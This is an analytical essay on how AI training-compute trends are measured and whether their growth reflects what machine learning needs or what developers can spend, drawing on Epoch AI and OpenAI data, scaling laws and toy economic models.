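# Does growth in AI training compute show what machine learning requires, or what developers can spend?

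## What the training-compute trend records

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a machine-learning model. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, to reduce its errors on a large body of examples. Each adjustment requires additions and multiplications. The total for the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year for more than a decade. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* puts AlexNet, the image classifier that brought many-layered neural networks to wide attention in 2012, at about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute with a public database of training runs, puts Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶, a billion times as many.

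Training compute may have grown this much because better models require it. Or perhaps developers ran the largest jobs their chips and budgets allowed, and would have done so even if smaller jobs could have reached the same results. A chart of training compute over time could look the same in both cases, so it helps to know where its numbers come from.

### Counting operations

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or one multiplication. OpenAI's analysis uses petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for 24 hours, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's methods page, does not adjust for numerical precision, so a 16-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one, although chips usually perform 16-bit operations much faster.

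Published figures nearly always cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. They leave out failed attempts, trial runs to choose settings, and experiments with new methods, because researchers seldom report the compute these use, as Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) explains. The omission can change the direction of the trend. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final training run shrank between these two 2025 models, while total development compute probably rose. The evidence for the rise is OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, which went from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

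For a language model there is a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, so the total is about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure in Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP. For models that send each token through only part of the network, the formula includes only the parameters in use.

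If a developer has not published the size of the model or dataset, researchers can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by the peak speed of each chip, the utilisation and the training time. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice, typically 30–50% in large runs because they spend time waiting for memory and for one another. Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI image model whose training took the equivalent of one V100 chip running for about 2,500 days. At a peak speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, 86,400 seconds a day and an assumed utilisation of 0.3, the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The two methods can agree closely. For AlexNet, OpenAI got 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by counting operations and 5.0 × 10¹⁷ from chip time.

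Many commercial developers disclose neither set of facts, and Epoch AI infers compute for some of their models from test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute using models whose compute it knows, then finds the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. Its estimate is the median across tests. Its figure of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus comes from this procedure. When Epoch AI tested the procedure on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the procedure gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. One would expect an overestimate if DeepSeek's method got more out of each operation than its peers' methods did. These estimates assume the link between compute and performance that is in dispute here, so Epoch AI tells users to exclude them from any study of that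 link.

The margins of error are wide even without that complication. Epoch AI gives each entry a 90% interval, which extends a factor of 3 either way for its best estimates, 10 for the middle grade and 31 for the most speculative, of which it gives GPT-4 as an example. Such errors affect the measured growth rate less over longer periods. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a threefold error in one endpoint changes the rate measured over ten years only to 4.0 or 5.0, depending on the direction of the error. Over two years, the same error changes it to 2.6 or 7.8.

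### The series and their growth rates

"AI and Compute", by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, published by OpenAI in 2018, estimated the training compute behind well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and were described in enough detail to make an estimate possible. Between 2012 and 2018 that compute doubled every 3.4 months and rose 300,000-fold in all. An addendum extended the series back to 1959 and found that compute doubled about every two years before 2012, close to the rate at which the number of transistors on a chip doubles under Moore's law.

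*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) used about eight times as many systems and found a different pattern. It covers 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022 and divides the history into three eras. Training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards. From late 2015 a separate group of very large models appeared, most of them from big companies. These models used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest, and their compute doubled about every 10 months. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out this group by eye, then found a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice, and they say they are not confident in the division.

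In an update with data to May 2024, Epoch AI found that training compute grew 4.1× a year for "notable" models, meaning those with more than 1,000 citations, a record on a recognised test, historical importance or wide use in a product. It grew 5.3× a year for "frontier" models, defined as those among the ten largest at their release. Epoch AI recommended summarising the trend as 4–5× a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November of that year, gives 5× a year for frontier language models since 2020; Epoch AI's 90% interval is 4× to 6×. For frontier models after 2018, Epoch AI estimates that faster chips contributed 1.41× a year, more chips 1.69× and longer runs 1.53×.

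A doubling time of T months corresponds to a yearly factor of 2^(12/T), which puts the rates on one scale:

| Series | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | well-known, compute-heavy results | 2012–2018 | about 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | all milestones | 1952–2010 | 1.5× | 21.3 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | regular-scale | 2010–2022 | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
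| Sevilla and colleagues | large-scale | 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI | notable | 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI | ten largest at release | 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI | frontier language models | 2020–2026 | 5× | 5.2 months |

These differences compound quickly. Five years at 11.5× multiply compute about 200,000-fold, and five years at 4.5× less than 2,000-fold.

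### Which models count

The growth rates in the table differ partly because of the period covered and partly because of the models chosen. For example, Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year between June 2017 and May 2024, about twice the rate for notable models in general. Language models started small and were catching up with the largest systems in other fields. After they caught up, around mid-2020, the compute of the ten largest grew about 5-fold a year, like the rest of the frontier. A single line fitted through the whole period mixes this catching-up with the growth of the frontier itself.

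AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing programs that DeepMind presented in 2017, have influenced the measured slope more than any other systems. They learned through reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for winning), and most of their training compute went into simulating games to generate data. AlphaGo Zero is the endpoint of OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase, so it steepens that series. It flattens a series that continues past 2017, because it used so much compute that later runs show less growth by comparison. Sevilla and colleagues report a 2021 calculation by Alex Lyzhov that GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier, which, taken at face value, would mean that growth had almost stopped.

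Epoch AI excludes both programs from its preferred fit because it considers them atypical of modern machine learning. Its estimate of growth in frontier training compute after 2018 is 4.2-fold a year without them and 3.3-fold with them. Sevilla and colleagues also find slower growth among record-setting models when the two programs are included, but they report the size of the effect inconsistently. The doubling time is 7.5 months without the programs, and with them it is one year in the paper's text and 8.5 months in its table.

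The exclusion is reasonable if the series is meant to show how much compute a typical modern model takes, because the excluded runs used most of theirs to simulate games. But AlphaGo Zero is as good as any other data point for showing what a rich laboratory could run in 2017, since DeepMind had the chips and used them.

Selection also affects which small training runs are included. OpenAI's analysis left some important results that needed little compute out of the trend and listed them separately. Among them was the original Transformer of 2017, the network design behind today's language models, which took 0.089 petaflop/s-days. Google's neural translation system of the year before, which is in the trend, took an estimated 79, or almost 900 times as much. The trend therefore describes compute-heavy results, and OpenAI wrote that "massive compute is certainly not a requirement to produce important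 results." Epoch AI's notability criteria are broader and admit small models, but one way a model can qualify is by setting a record on a well-known test. In periods when developers set records by training larger models, that criterion will tend to favour large runs.

### The newest models

In Epoch AI's data, the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3, from February 2025. Between GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, March 2023) and Grok 4, the compute used in the largest known training run rose about 24-fold in 28 months, close to 4× a year, which fits the earlier trend. Reliable data is scarce for the period since Grok 4, which is where current interest is greatest. In September 2026 the largest run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, by then more than a year old.

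Public evidence on the training compute of the closed frontier models of 2026 is fragmentary. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. To calculate total compute from that count, the hardware formula also requires the length of the run and the utilisation. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reports that Anthropic has stated that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov points out in the same discussion that the statement concerns most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest may have used more.

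Outsiders' guesses vary a lot. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an earlier forum essay, Nesov supposes 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a model that is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. Nesov, who follows the subject closely, had also guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for the company's Opus 4 models. After Anthropic's statement, he concluded that several of them probably took less than 10²⁶, which is less than a third of his guess.

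If the largest training run had grown 4–5× a year since GPT-4, it would have reached roughly 3 to 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by autumn 2026, more than any figure in the last two paragraphs. Growth in final runs may have slowed, or a developer may have made a run of that size without disclosing it. Public information is not enough to tell which. The same uncertainty applies to the 5× rate "since 2020", because the largest run it can include dates from 2025.

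### Scaling laws and efficiency

So far the numbers describe an input. To connect them with results, researchers use scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a set of training runs, for how a model's error falls as developers add compute, parameters and data while keeping the method the same. In its simplest form it reads

L(C) = E + a · C^(−b)

where L is the error, C the training compute and E the error that would remain however large the run; a and b are constants that come out of the fit. Take b = 0.05 for illustration. Ten times the compute then multiplies the reducible part of the error, a · C^(−b), by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a drop of 11%. To halve that part takes 2²⁰ times the compute, about a million. Under a fixed method, then, steady improvement calls for exponentially growing runs.

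But methods change, and so does algorithmic efficiency, the performance a method obtains per unit of training compute. The term includes gains from better data. One way to track it is by fixed-task compute, the least training compute anyone has used to reach a given score on a given test by a given date. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* reports that the Transformer surpassed an earlier network, seq2seq, at English-to-French translation three years later with 61 times less training compute. It also estimates that AlphaZero matched DeepMind's previous Go program, AlphaGo Zero, within a year with 8 times less.

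A compute-equivalent gain measures the same kind of progress as the factor by which an old method's compute would have to grow to match a new method. If the new method reaches some error with 10²⁴ FLOP and the old one needs 5 × 10²⁴, the gain is 5. The gain can vary with scale. Suppose two methods do equally well at some reference size and level off at the same irreducible error E, but beyond that size the reducible error falls with exponent 0.05 under the old method and 0.06 under the new. To match a run of the new method at 100 times the reference size, the old method would need 100^(0.06/0.05) ≈ 251 times the reference compute, a gain of about 2.5. At a million times the reference size, the gain is about 16. This improvement is scale-dependent, so a laboratory that compared the two methods only at the reference size would find no gain.

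Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference method. A run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a method ten times as efficient as the reference has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Growth factors also multiply, so if training compute rose 4.5-fold in a year and efficiency rose, say, threefold, effective compute would rise 13.5-fold. Measured rates of efficiency gain differ. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives higher estimates than earlier work, but they are broadly consistent with it.

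### Runs made and runs needed

The training-compute series contains none of this information about efficiency. Each point is an actual training run, and the runs reached different levels of performance. GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3 and was a much better model, but that ratio does not measure how much compute the improvement required. The method and the data had also changed, and those changes alone would reduce the compute needed for the same improvement. The ratio also does not show whether OpenAI's customers would have found a model trained with half the compute just as useful. The series records the full compute used to train AlphaGo Zero, although a year later DeepMind needed only an eighth as much to reach the same strength of play.

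The people who compiled the series have described it in both ways. Sevilla and colleagues write of "fast-growing compute requirements", while OpenAI, in the addendum to its analysis, tentatively attributes the trend to limits on how much compute researchers could use and to their willingness to spend on larger experiments. Neither description follows from the data, because the series records only training runs that took place. To show requirements, it would have to give the smallest run that could reach a fixed level of performance at each date.

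## The two readings and what each predicts

On the requirement reading, growth in training compute shows how much compute better machine learning needs; on the availability reading, it shows how much developers could obtain and pay for. The earliest public argument over the trend, in 2018, was about a related question, whether such fast growth should make people expect very capable systems sooner or later than they had thought. The answer depends on how much capability a given amount of compute produces, so that argument already contained the outline of most of the later disagreement.

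### The 2018 dispute

OpenAI's post *AI and compute* (2018), which announced the 3.4-month doubling time, opens by claiming that improvements in compute had been a key component of AI progress. OpenAI reasoned that more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance in many fields, and that the compute used to train a single model was the number most likely to track how powerful the best models are. It concluded that as long as the trend continued, it was worth preparing for "systems far outside today's capabilities." It also granted that a huge training run sometimes only exposes the shortcomings of current algorithms.

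Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, made the argument to Congress about six weeks later. In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he explained why artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, might arrive earlier than people commonly expect. He said data and compute were rapidly becoming less of a bottleneck. He counted more than 45 start-ups building new AI computers and expected breakthroughs to continue at the same rate or faster. But he also said OpenAI did not know whether the coming compute would be enough for AGI or whether the field would have to wait for a further breakthrough. In *OpenAI and the path toward safe AGI*, the abstract of a conference talk that September, Brockman (2018) attributed OpenAI's recent results to simple ideas coupled with large amounts of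 computation.

This forecast does not depend on the requirement reading. OpenAI explained the growth in compute mainly by researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them, which is an explanation based on availability. Far more capable systems would follow from that growth if extra compute makes systems much better, whatever the reason for buying it.

Ben Garfinkel (2018) questioned that step in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a guest post on the blog of the research group AI Impacts. He argued that if people had underestimated how fast compute was growing, they had overestimated the returns on it. They would also have overestimated how long the growth could last, since faster growth reaches physical and financial limits sooner. For the second point he cited *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey 2018), which estimated that the trend could last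 at most another 3.5 to 10 years.

An observer who had watched AI improve since 2012 might have assumed that the compute behind it doubled every two years. If it actually doubled every 3.4 months, there were about seven times as many doublings as she thought (24 / 3.4 ≈ 7). If compute produced the improvements she saw, and each doubling brought the same gain, that gain was about a seventh of what she had assumed. She can expect the same yearly progress as before if compute keeps doubling every 3.4 months, and about a seventh of it if growth slows to one doubling every two years. Neither case gives her a reason to expect faster progress than she already did.

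This argument has a gap. The observer could keep her old estimate of what a doubling of compute brings and conclude instead that better algorithms and data had contributed less than she thought. That would be the right correction if she already knew the return on compute from experiments with a fixed method. Garfinkel's worry about a slowdown would still apply, though, because progress that came mostly from compute will slow when growth in compute does.

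Garfinkel considered the pessimistic interpretation "something like the default one" because people usually interpret such data that way in other sciences. In drug research, spending has grown exponentially and discovery tools have become much more powerful, yet progress in developing new drugs has only held steady. The pharmaceutical industry worries about this pattern and calls it Eroom's law, which is Moore's law spelled backwards. Garfinkel also cited *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2018 paper by Bloom and colleagues that is similarly pessimistic about agriculture and semiconductor manufacturing. He did not rule out that AI is different, but he wanted clear and compelling reasons to think so.

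A weak point in the comparison is that AI in 2018 had no unit of output comparable to the number of new drugs. Because new drugs can be counted, it makes sense to say that drug output held steady while inputs grew. But someone who thought AI had made enormous progress between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero could accept every number in OpenAI's series and still think the returns were good.

### The threshold exception and the replies

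Garfinkel allowed one way of arguing for the optimistic view, which has three parts:

- (a) estimate the least compute that would give a machine the functions of a human brain, from evidence unrelated to the current return on compute;
- (b) predict that this amount will become available before growth reaches its limits;
- (c) argue that having it would be nearly enough to train, quickly, systems that do a large portion of what people can do.

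If all three hold, faster growth in compute brings the threshold closer, so it might be five years away instead of ten. He thought it very difficult to make all three convincing. The estimates Carey used illustrate the difficulty with part (a). Their median for simulating a brain is 10¹⁸ operations a second, but they range from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵. Simulating a brain at the median rate for 18 years, the length of a human childhood, would take about 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the estimate for Grok 4. If the median is right, part (b) has come true and the argument now depends on part (c). At the top of the range, the same 18 years would take ten million times as much compute.

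Garfinkel noted that OpenAI's compute series covers only the best-funded projects. The series is clearly relevant if progress depends on what the single least constrained team can do, but it implies relatively little about future progress if the compute that talented researchers typically have matters more. The original Transformer's training run was small, which is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

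The longest of the replies posted in 2019 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, began from a rough equation, capability = compute × algorithms. Someone who learns that compute is higher than they thought must raise their estimate of capability or lower their estimate of algorithm quality. Garfinkel lowered the estimate of algorithm quality, assuming people could already see how capable the systems were. The commenter agreed this was probably the right default, but thought people observe capability imprecisely, which leaves some room to raise the estimate of capability.

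The same author then relied on the threshold argument. High estimates of the brain's compute include the simulation of physical detail that may have nothing to do with thinking, the author argued, so figures of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations a second are more relevant. If those figures are right and the trend continues, a training run would pass the human-childhood mark within about two years. After that, human-level AI would require only better algorithms.

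A commenter there pointed out that the two sides forecast from different things.

Learning how fast compute was growing should lead someone who extrapolates from past progress to expect human-level AI later than they had before, and someone who forecasts from compute alone to expect it sooner. The reply's author conceded that Garfinkel would be right if people had a measure of how far AI was from human level and how fast it was closing the distance. Another commenter doubted that compute would reach a fixed ceiling, because chip makers build more factories when buyers will pay enough. That objection also matters for the availability reading, because it implies that the supply of compute depends partly on what developers expect to do with it.

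### Two claims about requirements

"AI requires more and more compute" can mean that a given task needs ever larger training runs (the fixed-task claim). It can also mean that each new level of performance needed about as much compute as developers used when they first reached it (the frontier claim).

The fixed-task claim is false if the compute needed for a fixed task falls over time, and all the available estimates show it falling. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* estimates that it falls by a factor of about three a year for the pre-training of language models, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes later stages of training and gives a factor of 16 to 60 a year for models from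 2023 to 2025. These estimates are far apart, but any factor above one refutes the claim. Few people would defend the claim stated this plainly, but talk of "growing compute requirements" can easily imply it.

The frontier claim is compatible with the same fall. Let C_min(P, t) be the least compute needed to reach performance P using the methods known at date t. Under the fixed-task claim, C_min rises over time while P stays the same. Under the frontier claim, developers who first reached level P at date t used roughly C_min(P, t), and this amount has risen because P has. Suppose one level takes 100 units of compute this year, the next level takes 400 next year, and efficiency triples in between. Next year the old level will take only about 33 units, even though the frontier will have moved from 100 to 400.

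Drug research follows the same pattern. A manufacturer can make a known drug cheaply, but finding the next one has become more expensive. Garfinkel's comparison is therefore relevant to the frontier claim but doesn't affect the fixed-task claim.

The frontier claim is hard to test. AlphaZero used an eighth of AlphaGo Zero's compute, but it came later and used a changed method. Refuting the claim would take a run of that size that succeeded with what DeepMind knew in 2017. Models that need less compute may also depend on earlier models that needed more. In distillation, developers train a model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model, so someone has to train the larger model first. Developing new methods can take a lot of compute too. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes work by a University of Chicago team, which found that researchers had needed large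 amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest algorithmic advances of the past, and could not simply scale up small versions. Some of the compute that looks wasteful in hindsight may therefore have helped researchers find the methods that made it unnecessary.

The frontier claim is also compatible with the availability reading. A developer that spends its budget well gets the best performance the budget can buy, so its compute will be close to C_min for that performance, whatever determined the budget. The requirement reading adds that the wanted level of performance came first and determined the compute, whereas on the availability reading the compute came first and determined the performance. Projections of the cost of further progress, like those that Neil Thompson of MIT and colleagues later made, depend on the frontier claim holding for levels of performance that nobody has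 reached yet.

### Why the compute series cannot decide

Suppose that frontier runs grow fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold. After three years the runs are 4³ = 64 times larger. A task from the starting year needs 3³ = 27 times less compute. Effective compute at the frontier has risen by 64 × 27 = 1,728. Now keep the growth in compute and change the growth in efficiency:

| Efficiency growth per year | Size of frontier runs after three years | Compute for an old task | Effective compute at the frontier |
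|---|---|---|---|
| none | 64× | unchanged | 64× |
| 3× | 64× | 27× less | 1,728× |
| 10× | 64× | 1,000× less | 64,000× |

A chart of training compute shows only one of the table's columns, the size of frontier runs, and that column is the same in every row. The chart would look the same whether a developer had made no progress in methods or had cut the compute needed for old tasks a thousandfold.

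However, the rows describe quite different models. With the illustrative scaling-law exponent of 0.05, the reducible part of the error falls by 19% in the first row, 31% in the second and 42% in the third.

The multiplication is a simplification because it treats compute and efficiency as independent factors, which they may not be. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by researchers at MIT FutureTech, attributes most of the last decade's gains in pre-training efficiency to scale-dependent improvements. If that is right, a method that cuts compute 27-fold at the frontier may save much less on the small run that an old task needs. Part of the efficiency gain in the table would then have appeared only because developers scaled up.

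### How a developer would respond to a better method

A toy model helps clarify what each reading predicts. Suppose a developer chooses how much training compute C to buy at a price p per operation, and its method has efficiency A, so its effective compute is AC. If someone then discovers a method ten times as efficient at every scale, the effect on C depends on what the developer is trying to do.

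With a **fixed target**, the developer wants a certain level of performance, which takes effective compute T, and has no use for more. It chooses C to make AC = T, so C = T/A. If A rises tenfold, C falls to a tenth.

Under a **binding budget**, the developer would always like a larger run but has only B dollars and spends them all, so C = B/p. Efficiency does not appear in the formula, so an efficiency gain leaves the run the same size. The developer puts the whole saving into a better model, much as Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, has described laboratories doing.

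**Logarithmic value.** The developer has plenty of money, and the value of its model is k · log(AC), with log the natural logarithm. It maximises value minus cost:

k · log(AC) − pC

The derivative with respect to C is k/C − p, so the best choice is C = k/p, which again does not depend on efficiency. A better method makes the model worth more, but it does not change how much value one per cent more compute adds. If k is $100 million, that is about $1 million under any method. The developer expands until one per cent more compute also costs $1 million, at which point the run costs $100 million.

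**Square-root value.** The value is k · √(AC), which levels off more slowly. Setting the extra value of one more operation equal to its price gives ½k · √(A/C) = p, so C = k²A/(4p²). Compute grows in proportion to A, so a tenfold gain in efficiency leads the developer to use ten times as much compute and spend ten times as much.

These cases are points on a continuous scale. If the value of an additional unit of effective compute falls as (AC)^(−θ), the developer chooses compute proportional to A^(1/θ − 1). Square-root value corresponds to θ = ½ and logarithmic value to θ = 1. With θ = 2, a tenfold gain in A cuts the chosen compute by a factor of about 3. As θ grows, the developer's behavior approaches that of one with a fixed target for effective compute.

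When greater efficiency leads people to use more of a resource, economists call it the rebound effect. Epoch AI warns that the rebound does not always outweigh the saving. In most studies of energy, the rebound is smaller than the saving, and better fuel economy in cars has mainly reduced costs. In water markets, by contrast, greater efficiency has often raised total consumption. Epoch AI argues that the outcome for AI depends on how well it substitutes for other things that companies buy, above all human labour. If it substitutes well, companies spend a larger share of their money on AI as it gets cheaper.

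The answer can change over time even for one technology. Computing became more than a trillion times cheaper between 1945 and 2006. Epoch AI reports that US spending on computing infrastructure rose from a negligible share of GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then declined as a share after the dot-com crash, even though prices kept falling. Epoch AI suggests that consumer markets had become saturated, which in the toy model means that θ rose.

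The toy model also assumes that the new method helps equally at every scale. Epoch AI distinguishes between a performance effect, where a better method improves the results of the largest runs, and an access effect, where it lets more developers reach an existing level of performance. It expects the main design changes in V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to help even at unprecedented scale, but says that distillation mostly widens access. A method that mostly widens access could cut the cost of matching last year's performance by a factor of ten without giving a frontier developer any reason to change the size of its next run.

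### Expected return

The binding budget and logarithmic value make the same predictions about efficiency and prices. In either case, if compute becomes half as expensive, the developer doubles its runs and leaves its spending unchanged. The predictions differ only when the developer receives more money.

| Developer | Efficiency rises tenfold | Compute costs half as much | Funds double |
|---|---|---|---|
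| Fixed target | run shrinks tenfold | no change | no change |
| Binding budget | no change | run doubles | run doubles |
| Logarithmic value | no change | run doubles | no change |
| Square-root value | run grows tenfold | run grows fourfold | no change |

The last column assumes that the fixed-target developer could already afford its target and that neither value-maximising developer was short of money. A developer with square-root value may well hit its budget before it reaches the run it wants, and from then on it behaves like a developer with a binding budget.

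A third possible explanation of the trend, besides need and availability, is that developers stopped at the size where they expected a larger run to bring in less than it cost. Such developers could have obtained more compute, and no particular result required as much as they used. OpenAI's own history contains a likely example. OpenAI writes that between 2014 and 2016, researchers got diminishing returns from spreading training over more chips, so larger runs "had limited value." On that description, the supply of chips was not the limit. The runs grew after researchers found methods that could use more chips.

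Competition might also keep compute unchanged when efficiency improves. Suppose two developers compete for customers worth V dollars, and each wins a share equal to its share of their combined effective compute. If both adopt the same better method, A cancels out of the shares. Each developer still buys V/(4p) operations, so the models improve but the training runs stay the same size.

All of these developers can produce the observed growth. For example, runs might grow fourfold a year while efficiency triples and prices stay constant. A developer with a target will produce this growth if the target rises twelvefold a year in effective compute, and one with a binding budget will produce it if the budget quadruples each year. If value is logarithmic, k has to quadruple each year. If value follows a square root, better methods already triple the run each year, so k has to rise by only about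 15%.

This limits what we can conclude from an observation that Epoch AI emphasizes. Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were becoming more efficient. That refutes the idea that better algorithms must reduce total spending, and it rules out a fixed target. But a rising target, a rising budget and a rising expected return all remain possible, and spending might have grown even faster without the efficiency gains.

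Recent spending figures also fit both readings. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Investors and customers provide this money because they expect something in return, so budgets and expected returns tend to rise together. Separating their effects requires a case in which chips or money became scarcer or more plentiful for reasons unrelated to what developers expected larger runs to achieve.

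The expected return also links the growth in compute to what machine learning requires, though loosely. A developer that trusts a scaling law will use it to estimate how much compute a given improvement takes, and will base its expected return on that estimate. Its spending then reflects what it believes is required, and that belief may be wrong.

### Observations that would favour each explanation

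The table lists observations that would favor one explanation over the others, provided nothing else important changed at the same time. "Requirement" here means the frontier claim plus the idea that the desired level of performance determined how much compute developers used.

| Observation | Favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Much smaller runs with the methods of the same date fall clearly short of the new level | Requirement, but only in part | The level did take about that much compute; a well-spent budget would give the same result |
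| Much smaller runs with the methods of the same date match the frontier model | Availability | The developer used compute that the result did not need |
| Frontier runs shrink after a large gain in efficiency | Requirement, or an expected return that levels off quickly | The developer wanted a certain level and little beyond it |
| Runs stay the same size after a large gain in efficiency | Availability or expected return | A binding budget and logarithmic value both predict this |
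| Runs and spending both grow because of a gain in efficiency | Expected return | Neither a fixed target nor a fixed budget allows it |
| Runs grow soon after chips or money become plentiful, with methods and prospects unchanged | Availability | The developer had wanted a larger run all along |
| Developers leave obtainable compute out of training for long periods | Requirement or expected return | A developer with a binding budget would have used it |
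| Runs shrink when commercial prospects worsen, although money and chips remain | Expected return | Neither the need nor the supply has changed |
| Training compute and efficiency both rise year after year | None of them | Targets, budgets and expected returns can all rise |

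## Where the growth came from: chips, money and time

A developer can enlarge a training run by using faster chips, using more chips or running them for longer. Progress in the chip industry may give a developer faster chips without a larger budget, but more chips and longer runs add chip-hours, which someone has to pay for. Most of the growth in frontier training runs came from chip-hours, so the trend is not mainly a record of hardware progress.

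### Speed, number and duration

Epoch AI split the growth in frontier models' training compute since 2018 into these three parts. It fitted an exponential trend to each, then repeated the fits on 500 random resamples of the models to see how much the results varied.

| Quantity | Growth per year (median) | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× |
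| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× |
| All three multiplied, for models with complete data | 4.27× | 3.58–4.93× |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62× |

The number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for about a third and faster chips for a little over a quarter. These shares are based on the logarithms of the growth factors, because the factors multiply.

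The first three medians multiply to only 3.65, well short of 4.17, because missing data means that each trend rests on a different set of models. A developer may publish the type of chip it used, for example, but not the number. When Epoch AI multiplied the three quantities for each model that had data on all of them, the product grew 4.27× a year, and the difference from the direct estimate was not statistically significant. Epoch AI left out utilisation because it had figures for only 22 models. In those, utilisation rose about 1.1× a year, which would account for about 7% of the growth.

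The split changes a little with the choice of models. Among the five largest models at release, the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth instead of 40%. If the series starts in 2017, chip speed grows 1.6× a year.

Longer training runs are the source of this growth most likely to end soon. In a separate analysis of language models, Epoch AI found that frontier runs had lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020. It argues that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, because a developer that waits can start with better chips and methods and may finish first. On the current trend, frontier runs would reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If run length then stopped growing and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 2.4× a year (1.41 × 1.69). Developers could make up the difference by using even more chips, but they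 would need all of them at the same time.

### Cheaper computation and larger budgets

A faster chip may also cost more, so the split into speed, number and time does not quite separate cheaper computation from higher spending. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, supplied the prices. They took 41 frontier models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and estimated what each final run cost in electricity and in lost hardware value. Chips lose value because better ones come out. The arithmetic speed that a dollar buys rises by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 10^0.14 ≈ 1.38, so a year-old chip is worth about 72% of its price. This gives

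hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is 0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10. A chip worth $10,000 that trains for 90 days loses about $800 of its value, and 10,000 such chips lose about $8 million.

By this method, the cost of a frontier run grew 2.4× a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Using cloud rental prices instead gives costs about twice as high but nearly the same growth, 2.5× a year. The least reliable prices are for Google's own chips, which Cottier and colleagues had to estimate because Google does not sell them. Excluding models trained on these chips raises the growth rate to 2.9× or 3.0× a year (the paper gives both figures).

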